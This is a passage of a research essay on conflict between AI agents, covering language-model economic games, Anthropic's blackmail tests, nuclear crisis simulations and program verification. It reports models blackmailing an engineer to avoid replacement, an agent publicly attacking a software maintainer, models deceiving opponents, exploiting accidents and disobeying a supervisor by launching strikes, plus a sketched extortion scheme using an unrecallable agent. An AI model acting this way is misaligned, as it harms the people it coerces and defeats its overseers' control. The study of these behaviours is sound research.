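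Powell's comparison of power does not account for agents' unequal skill at inspecting each other. A strong agent might be able to read a weak one's code and work out exactly how much it will concede, which would remove one cause of conflict. But the weak agent could not understand the strong one well enough to check whether it would keep a promise of peace, so it might prefer to fight while it still has some chance of winning.

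## Whether stronger models behave more strategically

If conflict becomes more deliberate as AI systems improve, stronger language models should already be better than weaker ones at recognising when selfish behaviour would benefit them, and more likely to act on it. Researchers have tested this with economic games. Some studies compare weak models with strong ones, and others compare ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

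### Free-riding with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) begins with a public goods game. Four players have 100 points each and either keep them or put them in a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, so it always ends up with more by keeping them. But if all four contribute, each gets 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does. Keeping one's points while others contribute is called free-riding. If all four try to free-ride, they all do worse than they could have, which makes the result a conflict in Clifton's broad sense.

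OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered straight away, but in a third of trials when it had to work through 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by about 58 percent, though such a request may imply that the first answer was wrong.

Li and Shirado then ran four pairs of models, each with one reasoning model and one without reasoning, through six games, with 100 trials per model in each game. Three of the games measure cooperation: the dictator game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can give 100 points to the other, who receives 200. The table shows the change from the model without reasoning to the one with it.

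| Models compared | Dictator game: average share given | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperated | Public goods game: cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

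The other three games measure whether a player will accept a loss to punish selfishness. In the ultimatum game, a player names the smallest offer it will accept, and if it rejects an offer, both sides get nothing. In the other two, a player can spend 6 points to take 30 from someone who was selfish towards it or towards a third player. GPT-4o punished on a third player's behalf in 98 percent of trials, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59 percent. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but results were mixed for the DeepSeek and Claude pairs.

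In a final experiment, groups of four agents played the public goods game for ten rounds without knowing when it would end. Groups of only GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less. An owner comparing agents within a mixed group would therefore prefer o1, even though groups with more o1 agents earned less.

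The Claude pair is the cleanest comparison because it is one model with reasoning switched on or off, and its behavior changed least. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o and o1 differently in ways unrelated to reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma even without reasoning.

### When agents can punish free-riders

People often sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't contribute. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the same opportunity. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 before dividing them equally. Agents also chose between a group without sanctions and one where they could spend a token to give another agent one token or take away three. Including 20 tokens set aside for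 sanctions, each agent would get 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
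| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

All four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models, which are the last five in the table. In the human experiment that inspired the design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

The o3-mini results complicate the paper's title, since contributions rose with reasoning effort. Payoffs still fell, apparently because the agents punished each other more. At high effort, the average contribution was 12.6 tokens, which should have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens a round (20 + 0.6 × 12.6 + 20). Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The agents averaged 37 tokens, so punishment reduced each agent's payoff by more than 10 tokens a round,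 compared with roughly 5 at medium effort and 2 at low. They would have averaged 40 if nobody had contributed or punished.

This looks more like a fight than free-riding does. But the high-effort and o1-preview results each come from a single run, and we can't tell from the payoffs alone whether the agents expected such losses.

### Weak models that could not see the collapse coming

An earlier experiment found that stronger models cooperated better. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource, such as a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain.

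GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full 12 months in 53 percent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 percent, GPT-4-turbo in 40 percent, Qwen-110B in 20 percent and the original GPT-4 in 7 percent. Eight others, including Llama-3-70B and GPT-3.5, never succeeded, and the smallest models exhausted the resource in the first month.

These failures look like mistakes. Even when a model chose a catch with no rivals, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Differences in this skill accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how long the models' resources lasted. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink, the resource lasted four months longer on average. An agent that knowingly overfished would have learned nothing from that sentence, although the sentence was intended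 as a moral nudge and may also have worked as one.

GovSim and the 2025 results together suggest that one kind of failure becomes less common as models grow more capable, while another appears. Weak models ruin the fishery because they cannot predict the effects of their catches, while reasoning models give up the gains from cooperation because they can work out which choices benefit them most. This pattern matches the predicted crossover from error-driven to calculated conflict.

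The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because the games reward different behavior. In GovSim, even a completely selfish agent benefits from making the fish last, so better reasoning should lead to more restraint. But in a single round of the public goods game, a selfish agent always does better by contributing less, so better reasoning should make it less cooperative. A model could therefore become more cooperative in the first game and less cooperative in the second with no change in its goals.

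That cannot be the whole explanation. Groups of o1 agents kept cooperating only about 20 percent of the time over ten rounds, even though sustained cooperation would have earned them far more. But those agents could not talk to each other, and in GovSim, agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22 percent more than agents that could. A better test would run the same range of models, from weak to strong, in both kinds of game.

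### Newer models move in opposite directions

If capability itself made models more selfish, each developer's newer models should cooperate less than its older ones. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found no such pattern. These are the cooperation rates across ten games, most of them variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game:

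- OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 39 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time.
- Google's became more cooperative, from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 29 percent for 2.5 Flash and 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.
- Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 to 40 percent of the time, and four larger Claude models 69 to 72 percent.

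Reasoning made almost no difference in the two models that Affonso tested with and without it. The two versions of Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 28.5 percent to 26.5 percent with reasoning.

Frequent cooperation can still be calculated. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first of ten rounds and more than half the time up to the ninth. It never cooperated in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in that round. So Google's newer models may cooperate more partly because they look further ahead. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models differed less in how often they cooperated, but their cooperation depended more on the other player's strategy.

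Models that free-rode did not bargain harder, either. In Affonso's negotiation games, models asked for 32 to 51 percent of what was at stake, regardless of how cooperative they were elsewhere. On a measure of risk-taking that drew on two versions of Chicken, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09, so few were inclined to gamble on the other side swerving.

This is a preprint by a single author. The strongest models played each game only once against each of several fixed strategies, and they did not play against one another. The trial counts for the two parts of the study add up to more than the total it reports.

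### How much depends on the set-up

The same model can behave very differently from one study to the next. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Affonso's games its cooperation rate never exceeded 18.5 percent in any round, including the first. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 trials of the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet it never free-rode in the game with sanctions. These gaps are as large as the biggest effects of reasoning, so it is risky to generalize about a model from one game.

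The amount of history a model sees can matter just as much. According to *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87 percent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw no record of earlier play and 25 percent with the longest record, although its abilities were the same in every condition. Three other models stayed near 100 percent regardless of the record's length.

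Models may also recognise the games. Many textbooks cover the Prisoner's Dilemma and explain that a rational player defects, so a reasoning model might be recalling the standard answer rather than working out its interests. In the game with sanctions, agents that drifted towards defection cited Nash equilibrium far more often than cooperative ones. To check whether the wording was responsible, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold the game as a story to Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and both models behaved much as before. However, the models may still have recognised the game from its payoffs, which the story did not disguise.

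Li and Shirado suggest that training explains both parts of their result. Developers use human feedback to make models helpful and considerate, which may make them generous by default. Reasoning techniques come partly from work on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. If this explanation is right, reasoning may weaken the generosity that developers instilled mainly in quick answers, and developers could train models to be generous in longer reasoning too. The small change in Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

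### Blackmail and other threats

Free-riding is a poor guide to how a model would use threats, because a free-rider keeps its points, while carrying out a threat usually means giving something up. An agent that, like o1, is reluctant to give up points to punish others might therefore find it harder to make a threat believable unless it could commit itself in advance to carrying it out.

In the best-known tests of threats, the victims are people. In a scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, an AI agent learns that a company plans to replace it and that the engineer responsible is having an affair, which the agent can threaten to reveal. The software developer Simon Willison reported at the time that Anthropic tested 16 models on scenarios of this kind, and that models from every developer resorted to blackmail or other sabotage in at least some cases. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate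 strategic reasoning" and not to confusion, according to its text as reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

Blackmail then fell as Claude models became more capable. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 percent of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and every later Claude model never did. Anthropic credits changes in training. In one experiment, training on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Rewriting the examples so that the AI also deliberated about its values lowered it to 3 percent.

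These figures measure models' inclinations rather than their abilities. A model that refuses to blackmail may still understand how blackmail works, and it may refuse only in situations similar to its training. Anthropic notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

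Repeating a test is less informative once the test is public. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the blackmail scenario on four models in a small replication, and all of them refused under standard prompting. The paper's explanation is that developers now train their models to refuse this scenario, so learning anything would require a harder and less public one.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers for misconduct in new scenarios. They warn against using their results to rank models, because they ran each scenario only 20 times per model and tailored many details to particular models. A model may also behave better or worse if it realises it is being tested. They do cite one case from outside the laboratory. After a volunteer maintainer of the matplotlib software library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published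 a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

Threats between AI agents have received less study, apart from war games such as Payne's simulated nuclear crises. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to persuade, deceive or coerce other agents, and gave the coercers tools that could penalize their targets. In tests where one agent had to approve another's work, threats were less effective than lies. Coercion was also harder to elicit, but most models that did coerce made explicit threats.

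In another test, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. Agents that used deception reliably got the time they wanted. Threats also worked in some negotiations, but others ended with no meeting, which largely cancelled out the gains. The agents were following instructions, so the experiment shows that they will make threats when their owners ask, but not whether stronger models are more inclined to do so.

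## An experiment in which accidents and deliberate escalation meet

In the economic games, models could free-ride or punish each other, but no move went wrong by accident. Payne (2026) studied accident and calculation together in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a crisis, and the game sometimes replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one.

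The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The paper had not gone through peer review, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

Payne cites two earlier experiments as the most relevant. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

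### How the game worked

One state, Alpha, had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other, Beta, had a much larger army. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced a move, which Payne calls a signal, and chose its real move, which did not have to match. The models moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 moves described in words. Payne gave each move a score that the models could not see.

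| Score | Moves |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military moves |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear warnings, from an announcement to a direct threat |
| 450 | First use of a nuclear weapon, against a military target |
| 575 | Nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland |
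| 725 | Several tactical (battlefield) nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threat to destroy major cities |
| 950 | Final warning before an all-out strike |
| 1000 | Full nuclear war, with strikes on the capital and population centres |

The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. However, threats at 850 and 950 counted only as 350 until one side had made a move of 450 or more, so threats against cities gained much less territory before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

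Accidents could happen only at 125 or above. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, and an accident raised the move by one to three steps on the ladder. The affected side learned that the escalation was unintended, while its opponent saw only the result.

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

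### Signs of calculation

When little was at stake, in moves below 200, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. But it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of its moves between 200 and 500 and 60 percent of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

Accidents may have inflated these percentages, since a move raised by accident would also exceed its signal. But they cannot explain every case. In one game, Claude announced that it would deploy nuclear weapons near the front (175) and then threatened to destroy cities (850), a jump of six steps, whereas accidents could add at most three.

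It is less clear whether such a signal could deceive anyone. In one passage of the appendix, Payne treats signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but in another he writes that the opponent saw them only on the next turn, after both sides had moved. If the second passage is right, Claude's false signals could have affected only its reputation.

GPT-5.2 provides a plainer example of a calculated gamble. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with a deadline. It was behind on the final turn of one game, a race for mineral deposits. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was "extremely dangerous" but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then used one and won.

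No model ever chose a concession. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 percent of their moves. Threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level moves. For moves at 450 or above, the figure is 18 percent in the main text and 14 percent (4 out of 28) in a count in the appendix.

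Much of this could come from the rules, and a model that never conceded may simply have been playing to win. The side that made the lower move lost territory to the other. In Fearon's model, peace spares both sides the losses of war, and they can share that benefit. Payne's game offered almost no such benefit, because damage to each side's forces did not count towards victory. The only shared disaster in the victory rules was both sides choosing full nuclear war on the same turn.

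Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest another explanation. Models learn from public writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve and much less about how to de-escalate or accept defeat. The models might therefore be imitating Cold War strategists, much as a model playing the Prisoner's Dilemma might recite the textbook answer. The briefings could have had a similar effect. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, but Payne's profile of Beta's leader had already called him unpredictable and cunning.

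The games between copies of the same model cast doubt on the idea that believable threats keep the peace. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, but they reached the nuclear part of the ladder on turn 4 and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond the mildest nuclear warning. Credibility seems to have made each pair more confident in what it was already inclined to do, although one game per pair is very little evidence.

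### Two wars that GPT-5.2 did not choose

Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Full nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser move, the final warning (950) in one and several tactical strikes (725) in the other, and the accident rule raised it to full nuclear war (1000).

An accident alone could not have caused either war. If a model had only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons (125), the worst possible accident would have produced a nuclear threat (350). An accident could lead to full nuclear war only from 725 or above. GPT-5.2 deliberately escalated that far each time, and an accident took it the rest of the way to full nuclear war. The second term of the three-part risk model represents this kind of danger, in which errors do more harm because the threats are already serious.

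The two wars are still not purely error-driven. GPT-5.2 wrote that its tactical strikes were meant to stop the opponent "without immediately triggering strategic homeland targeting", so it had apparently considered the possibility of such attacks. As in brinkmanship, it accepted some risk of a catastrophe it was trying to avoid.

Error also contributed to Gemini's war. Gemini launched its all-out strike on turn 4 of a scenario whose briefing had warned that the opponent was preparing to strike first. It interpreted GPT-5.2's repeated final warnings as cover for the last preparations. The attack was deliberate, but it was driven by a frightening briefing and an uncertain reading of the opponent's intentions.

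The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war. Several footnotes say it did, while the main text and the appendix explain that the rule raised its moves. Payne also presents the second war as a case of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, and lists a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1000. But GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, the same move it signaled, and the rule raised it to 1000.

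A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to the accident rule because accidents could only escalate a crisis, and because Payne's totals count the moves they escalated as the models' own behavior. The post also criticizes the news coverage for emphasizing that nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games. Moves at that level made up at most 11 percent of even the most aggressive model's actions.

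The post also suggests that Claude was lucky never to reach full nuclear war. Payne argues that Claude had a firm limit, since it threatened cities ten times and went no further. A rough calculation supports the post if we look only at outcomes. Suppose each of those ten threats had a 15 percent chance of being followed by an accident, and that jumps of one, two and three steps were equally likely. Two of the three jumps lead from 850 to full nuclear war, so each threat had a 10 percent chance of ending there. Claude would then have had only a 35 percent chance of avoiding it all ten times, or 71 percent if the chance of an accident were 5 percent. Claude's choices are better evidence of a limit than its results, but GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war either.

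### Why nobody admitted an accident

After an accident, the affected model could tell its opponent that the escalation was unintended. No model ever did, although the instructions prompted each one to consider it.

Some models planned to take advantage of the accident instead. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it was more willing to take risks than it was, and decided to use this to secure its gains. GPT-5.2 saw a similar chance to appear unpredictable, which it called a "madman" window. Claude noted that an earlier accident could provide cover for a nuclear move it was about to make on purpose.

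Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. But the opponents' assumption may have been reasonable, given how often the models broke their word on purpose.

To see why, suppose one in ten of a rival's nuclear-level moves is an accident, and accidents always exceed what the rival signaled. Suppose also that the rival deliberately exceeds its signal in 60 percent of its other moves. Of every 100 moves, 10 exceed the signal by accident and 54 on purpose, so a move that exceeds the signal has only a 16 percent chance of being an accident. If the rival deliberately exceeded its signal in just 3 percent of its other moves, that chance would be 79 percent.

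Deception therefore makes accidents harder to recognize. A rival with an honest record could expect the benefit of the doubt after a mistake, but a habitual bluffer would probably face retaliation. Admitting the mistake might not help the bluffer much, because it could make the same excuse after a deliberate attack. Calculated behavior and error make each other more dangerous in this case, which is a reason to expect that a mix of the two would cause trouble that neither would cause alone.

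### How far the games resemble a mixed regime

The models could make extremely serious threats, and they also made mistakes that Payne had not built into the experiment. In a standoff with a 12-turn deadline, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out an earlier nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve, so it expected a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini made a similar mistake in two other games, predicting restraint just before GPT-5.2's most extreme moves.

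Such lapses recurred, with GPT-5.2's forecasts falling at least 200 points short of the opponent's actual move 11 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for Gemini and 6 percent for Claude. Some of those surprises may have been accidents that no one could have predicted.

This matches the description of a mixed regime, but the forecast also requires the middle range to be more dangerous than what comes before and after it. Payne's three models come from different developers and do not form a series from weak to strong. He also set the chance of an accident himself, so a far more capable model would have had just as many accidents if it had made the same moves at the same assessed risk. The games therefore cannot show whether accidents become rarer as systems improve.

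Other simulations provide a little evidence about capability. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic actions, and models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. This is evidence against the hope that reasoning alone will make models show restraint, but it does not show that the danger grows with capability.

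GPT-5.2's change in behavior under deadlines is also hard to interpret because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. One warned that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the other faced annihilation. Another told the models that they faced the destruction of their regime and that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have responded to these warnings as much as to the deadline. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the two, but thinks the deadline is the more likely cause because each model behaved similarly across scenarios. GPT-5.2 played eight games with deadlines, so a couple of different results would change the finding considerably.

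### Asking the same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how stable decisions like those in Payne's game are, though they did not repeat the game itself. They described 76 crises to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and asked what a particular country should do. The models chose among no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times.

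All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. GPT-5.2 was close to average, at 47 and 21 percent. Payne's 21 games were spread over seven scenarios and three pairs of rivals, and many might therefore have ended differently if they had been replayed.

The models also differed in how consistent their answers were, which bears on the distinction between error and calculation. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose nuclear options more often than most models, but 78 percent of those answers came from questions on which it also gave non-nuclear answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer all five times on 72 percent of the questions, and it recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of its answers. DeepSeek's nuclear answers look largely like instability,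 while Gemini's look more like settled judgement. However, the questions had no right answers, so an inconsistent answer was not necessarily a mistake.

A sound calculation should not depend on the language a model reasons in. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

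Nuclear use was also much rarer than in Payne's games, at under 2 percent of answers for every model, although nuclear threats made up between 8 and 22 percent. The models in this test were not competing with an opponent for territory. They gave a single piece of advice and never had to deal with the response to it, which may have made restraint easier.

Other simulations suggest that decisive nuclear victories are not typical either. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear strikes were usually limited and most crises ended in stalemates, pauses or further bargaining. In Payne's game, a large enough lead ended the contest at once, so a sudden escalation could win before the other side could respond.

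Outside simulations, accidents happen without a rule to produce them. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that laboratories were training or testing reached external computer systems because they capably pursued a goal in an environment that people had set up badly. None of these incidents was a dispute between AI systems.

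## Whether the power to threaten arrives before the power to verify

The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents can already break into outsiders' computer systems. They are much less able to prove to one another what they have committed to do. If agents can make believable threats years before they can reliably check each other's commitments, they will be able to extort during those years but not to make peace safely. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a page from an online course, illustrates why the order matters with the example of fast cars and seat belts, where the number of road deaths depends on which comes into use first.

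### Why a threat needs less than a treaty

To make a credible threat, a party needs the power to do harm and a commitment to use it that the victim believes. A treaty requires more, because each side has to verify what the other has committed to.

In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, A expects 50 from a fight and B expects 30. Suppose they agree to disarm and split the prize 60–40, but a side that secretly keeps its weapons can take everything. Both will sign only if B is more than 75 percent sure that A will comply (40 × 0.75 = 30) and A is more than 83 percent sure that B will (60 × 0.83 ≈ 50).

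Suppose A instead threatens B with damage worth 50. If B is certain that A has bound itself to attack unless paid, B will pay up to 50. If B thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that A has done so, it will still pay up to 20, so A can lower its demand to match B's doubts. The parties to a treaty can also start small, for example by disarming in stages. But some steps, such as letting a rival inspect one's defences, are hard to take halfway.

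A treaty also requires more checking than a threat, because A has to show that it has kept no way of attacking, whereas a threat only requires it to show one way in which it will attack. But a threat can raise a similar problem, because the victim may wonder whether A has kept a secret way to call the attack off.

### Automated retaliation

The best-known attempt to automate a threat is the Soviet Perimeter system, or Dead Hand. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision.

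Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a fully automated system would make a threat more believable, because a computer would not take the ruinous consequences of carrying it out into account unless someone programmed it to. There is no historical data on such systems in nuclear coercion, so they tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin first vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, then explicitly threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses them. In some versions Putin kept control of the launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically.

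In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, automation raised the average estimate of the chance of a nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points and the perceived risk of an accidental launch by 13 points. The share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's red line was 20 percent with automation and 11 percent without it.

The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

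The third experiment, with 117 members of Parliament, is the most relevant to how governments would react. The politicians put the chance of a nuclear strike at 34 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent after the explicit threat and 39 percent when the threat was automated, so automation added almost nothing to the threat's credibility. Yet they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the red line when a computer controlled the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or found backing down from a machine easier to justify to their voters.

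These results support only a modest version of the claim that automation makes threats work. They may also overstate the effect, because respondents learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. Someone making a real threat would have to supply that proof, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the system is on could weaken the threat.

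A criminal could try something similar without missiles by starting an AI agent on some computers, giving up his own access to them, and telling the victim that nobody can stop the agent. This is possible but not a documented practice. The threat would work only if the victim believed that the agent would attack and that the criminal had no hidden off switch. He could convince victims that it would attack by letting it attack a few who refuse to pay.

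Giving up the power to recall an agent also removes a safeguard against error. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on. The automated system in the British experiments would launch on a warning alone, so no one could make such a judgement. Even keeping a person in charge may not be enough, since people tend to trust computers too much.

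### Reading an opponent's program

Verification has also advanced, at least for agents made of readable code. In a 2013 tournament, computer programs received each other's source code before playing. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyse that code failed so badly that the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models do much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. With comments removed and the strategies' names disguised, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time, while the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached 75 percent even when it reasoned step by step. Scrambling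 every name in the code lowered o4-mini's score only to 84 percent. Strategies that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

Suppose one program in ten is a cheat and a reader is right 88 percent of the time about both honest and dishonest programs. Of 100 programs, it would accept about 79 honest ones and one cheat, and reject 11 honest ones. That might be good enough for everyday trade, where a single bad deal does little harm, but not for a treaty in which one undetected cheat could take everything.

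Someone determined to cheat would also write code that the language model checking it tends to misjudge. The strategies in the test came from a public library, and the people who wrote them were not trying to fool a language model. The test also covered only play against a partner that always cooperates, so it did not show whether the models could predict how a program would play against other partners.

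In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested deception among agents based on the model Kimi K2, which wrote programs to play against each other. Only agents instructed to deceive often wrote code meant mainly to mislead the opponent. They did not do much better than their opponents, which is encouraging. But each program was binding for only ten rounds, after which the agent could rewrite it.

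In Glass's game, each player writes its strategy in plain English instead of code, and a language model reads both documents and decides whether one player shares a sum of money with the other. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. Unlike a program that compares texts, a language model can recognise the same promise in different words, but it sometimes misreads a cooperative strategy. When the sum is 60, a player loses about as much by missing out on one share as by sharing five times, so being misread costs much more than being too generous.

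The language model also carries out each strategy as written, so no player can publish one document and follow another. Real agents could.

### From readable code to neural networks

A language model's decisions come from billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read the way they would read a program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied code partly because it avoids this problem. An agent could write a short program and promise to obey it, but its rival would then have to check that the agent cannot act outside the program.

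Several tools might help with this, though none of them yet proves what an agent will do.

- Model specifications are documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Outsiders can read the published ones, but to find out whether a model follows its specification, they mostly have to test it. As Anthropic's blackmail tests showed, good behavior in familiar scenarios may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.
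- Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. It could one day reveal a hidden commitment, but none of the game experiments above relied on it.
- Trusted hardware can vouch that a processor is running a particular program or set of weights. This would stop an agent from showing a rival one version of itself and running another. It does not explain what the weights will do.

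Agents may be able to cooperate without such complete access. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that agents may know only that they come from the same company or model family, or may be able to question each other without seeing each other's weights. In their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation increased as programs learned more about each other. But that game gives players no way to threaten each other, and partial verification can raise the risk of conflict when threats are possible.

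*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by DiGiovanni, gives examples of commitment abilities that AI systems might develop and of partial commitments they might make early on. The table assesses how each could affect threats and bargains.

| Ability or commitment | Effect on threats | Effect on bargains | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
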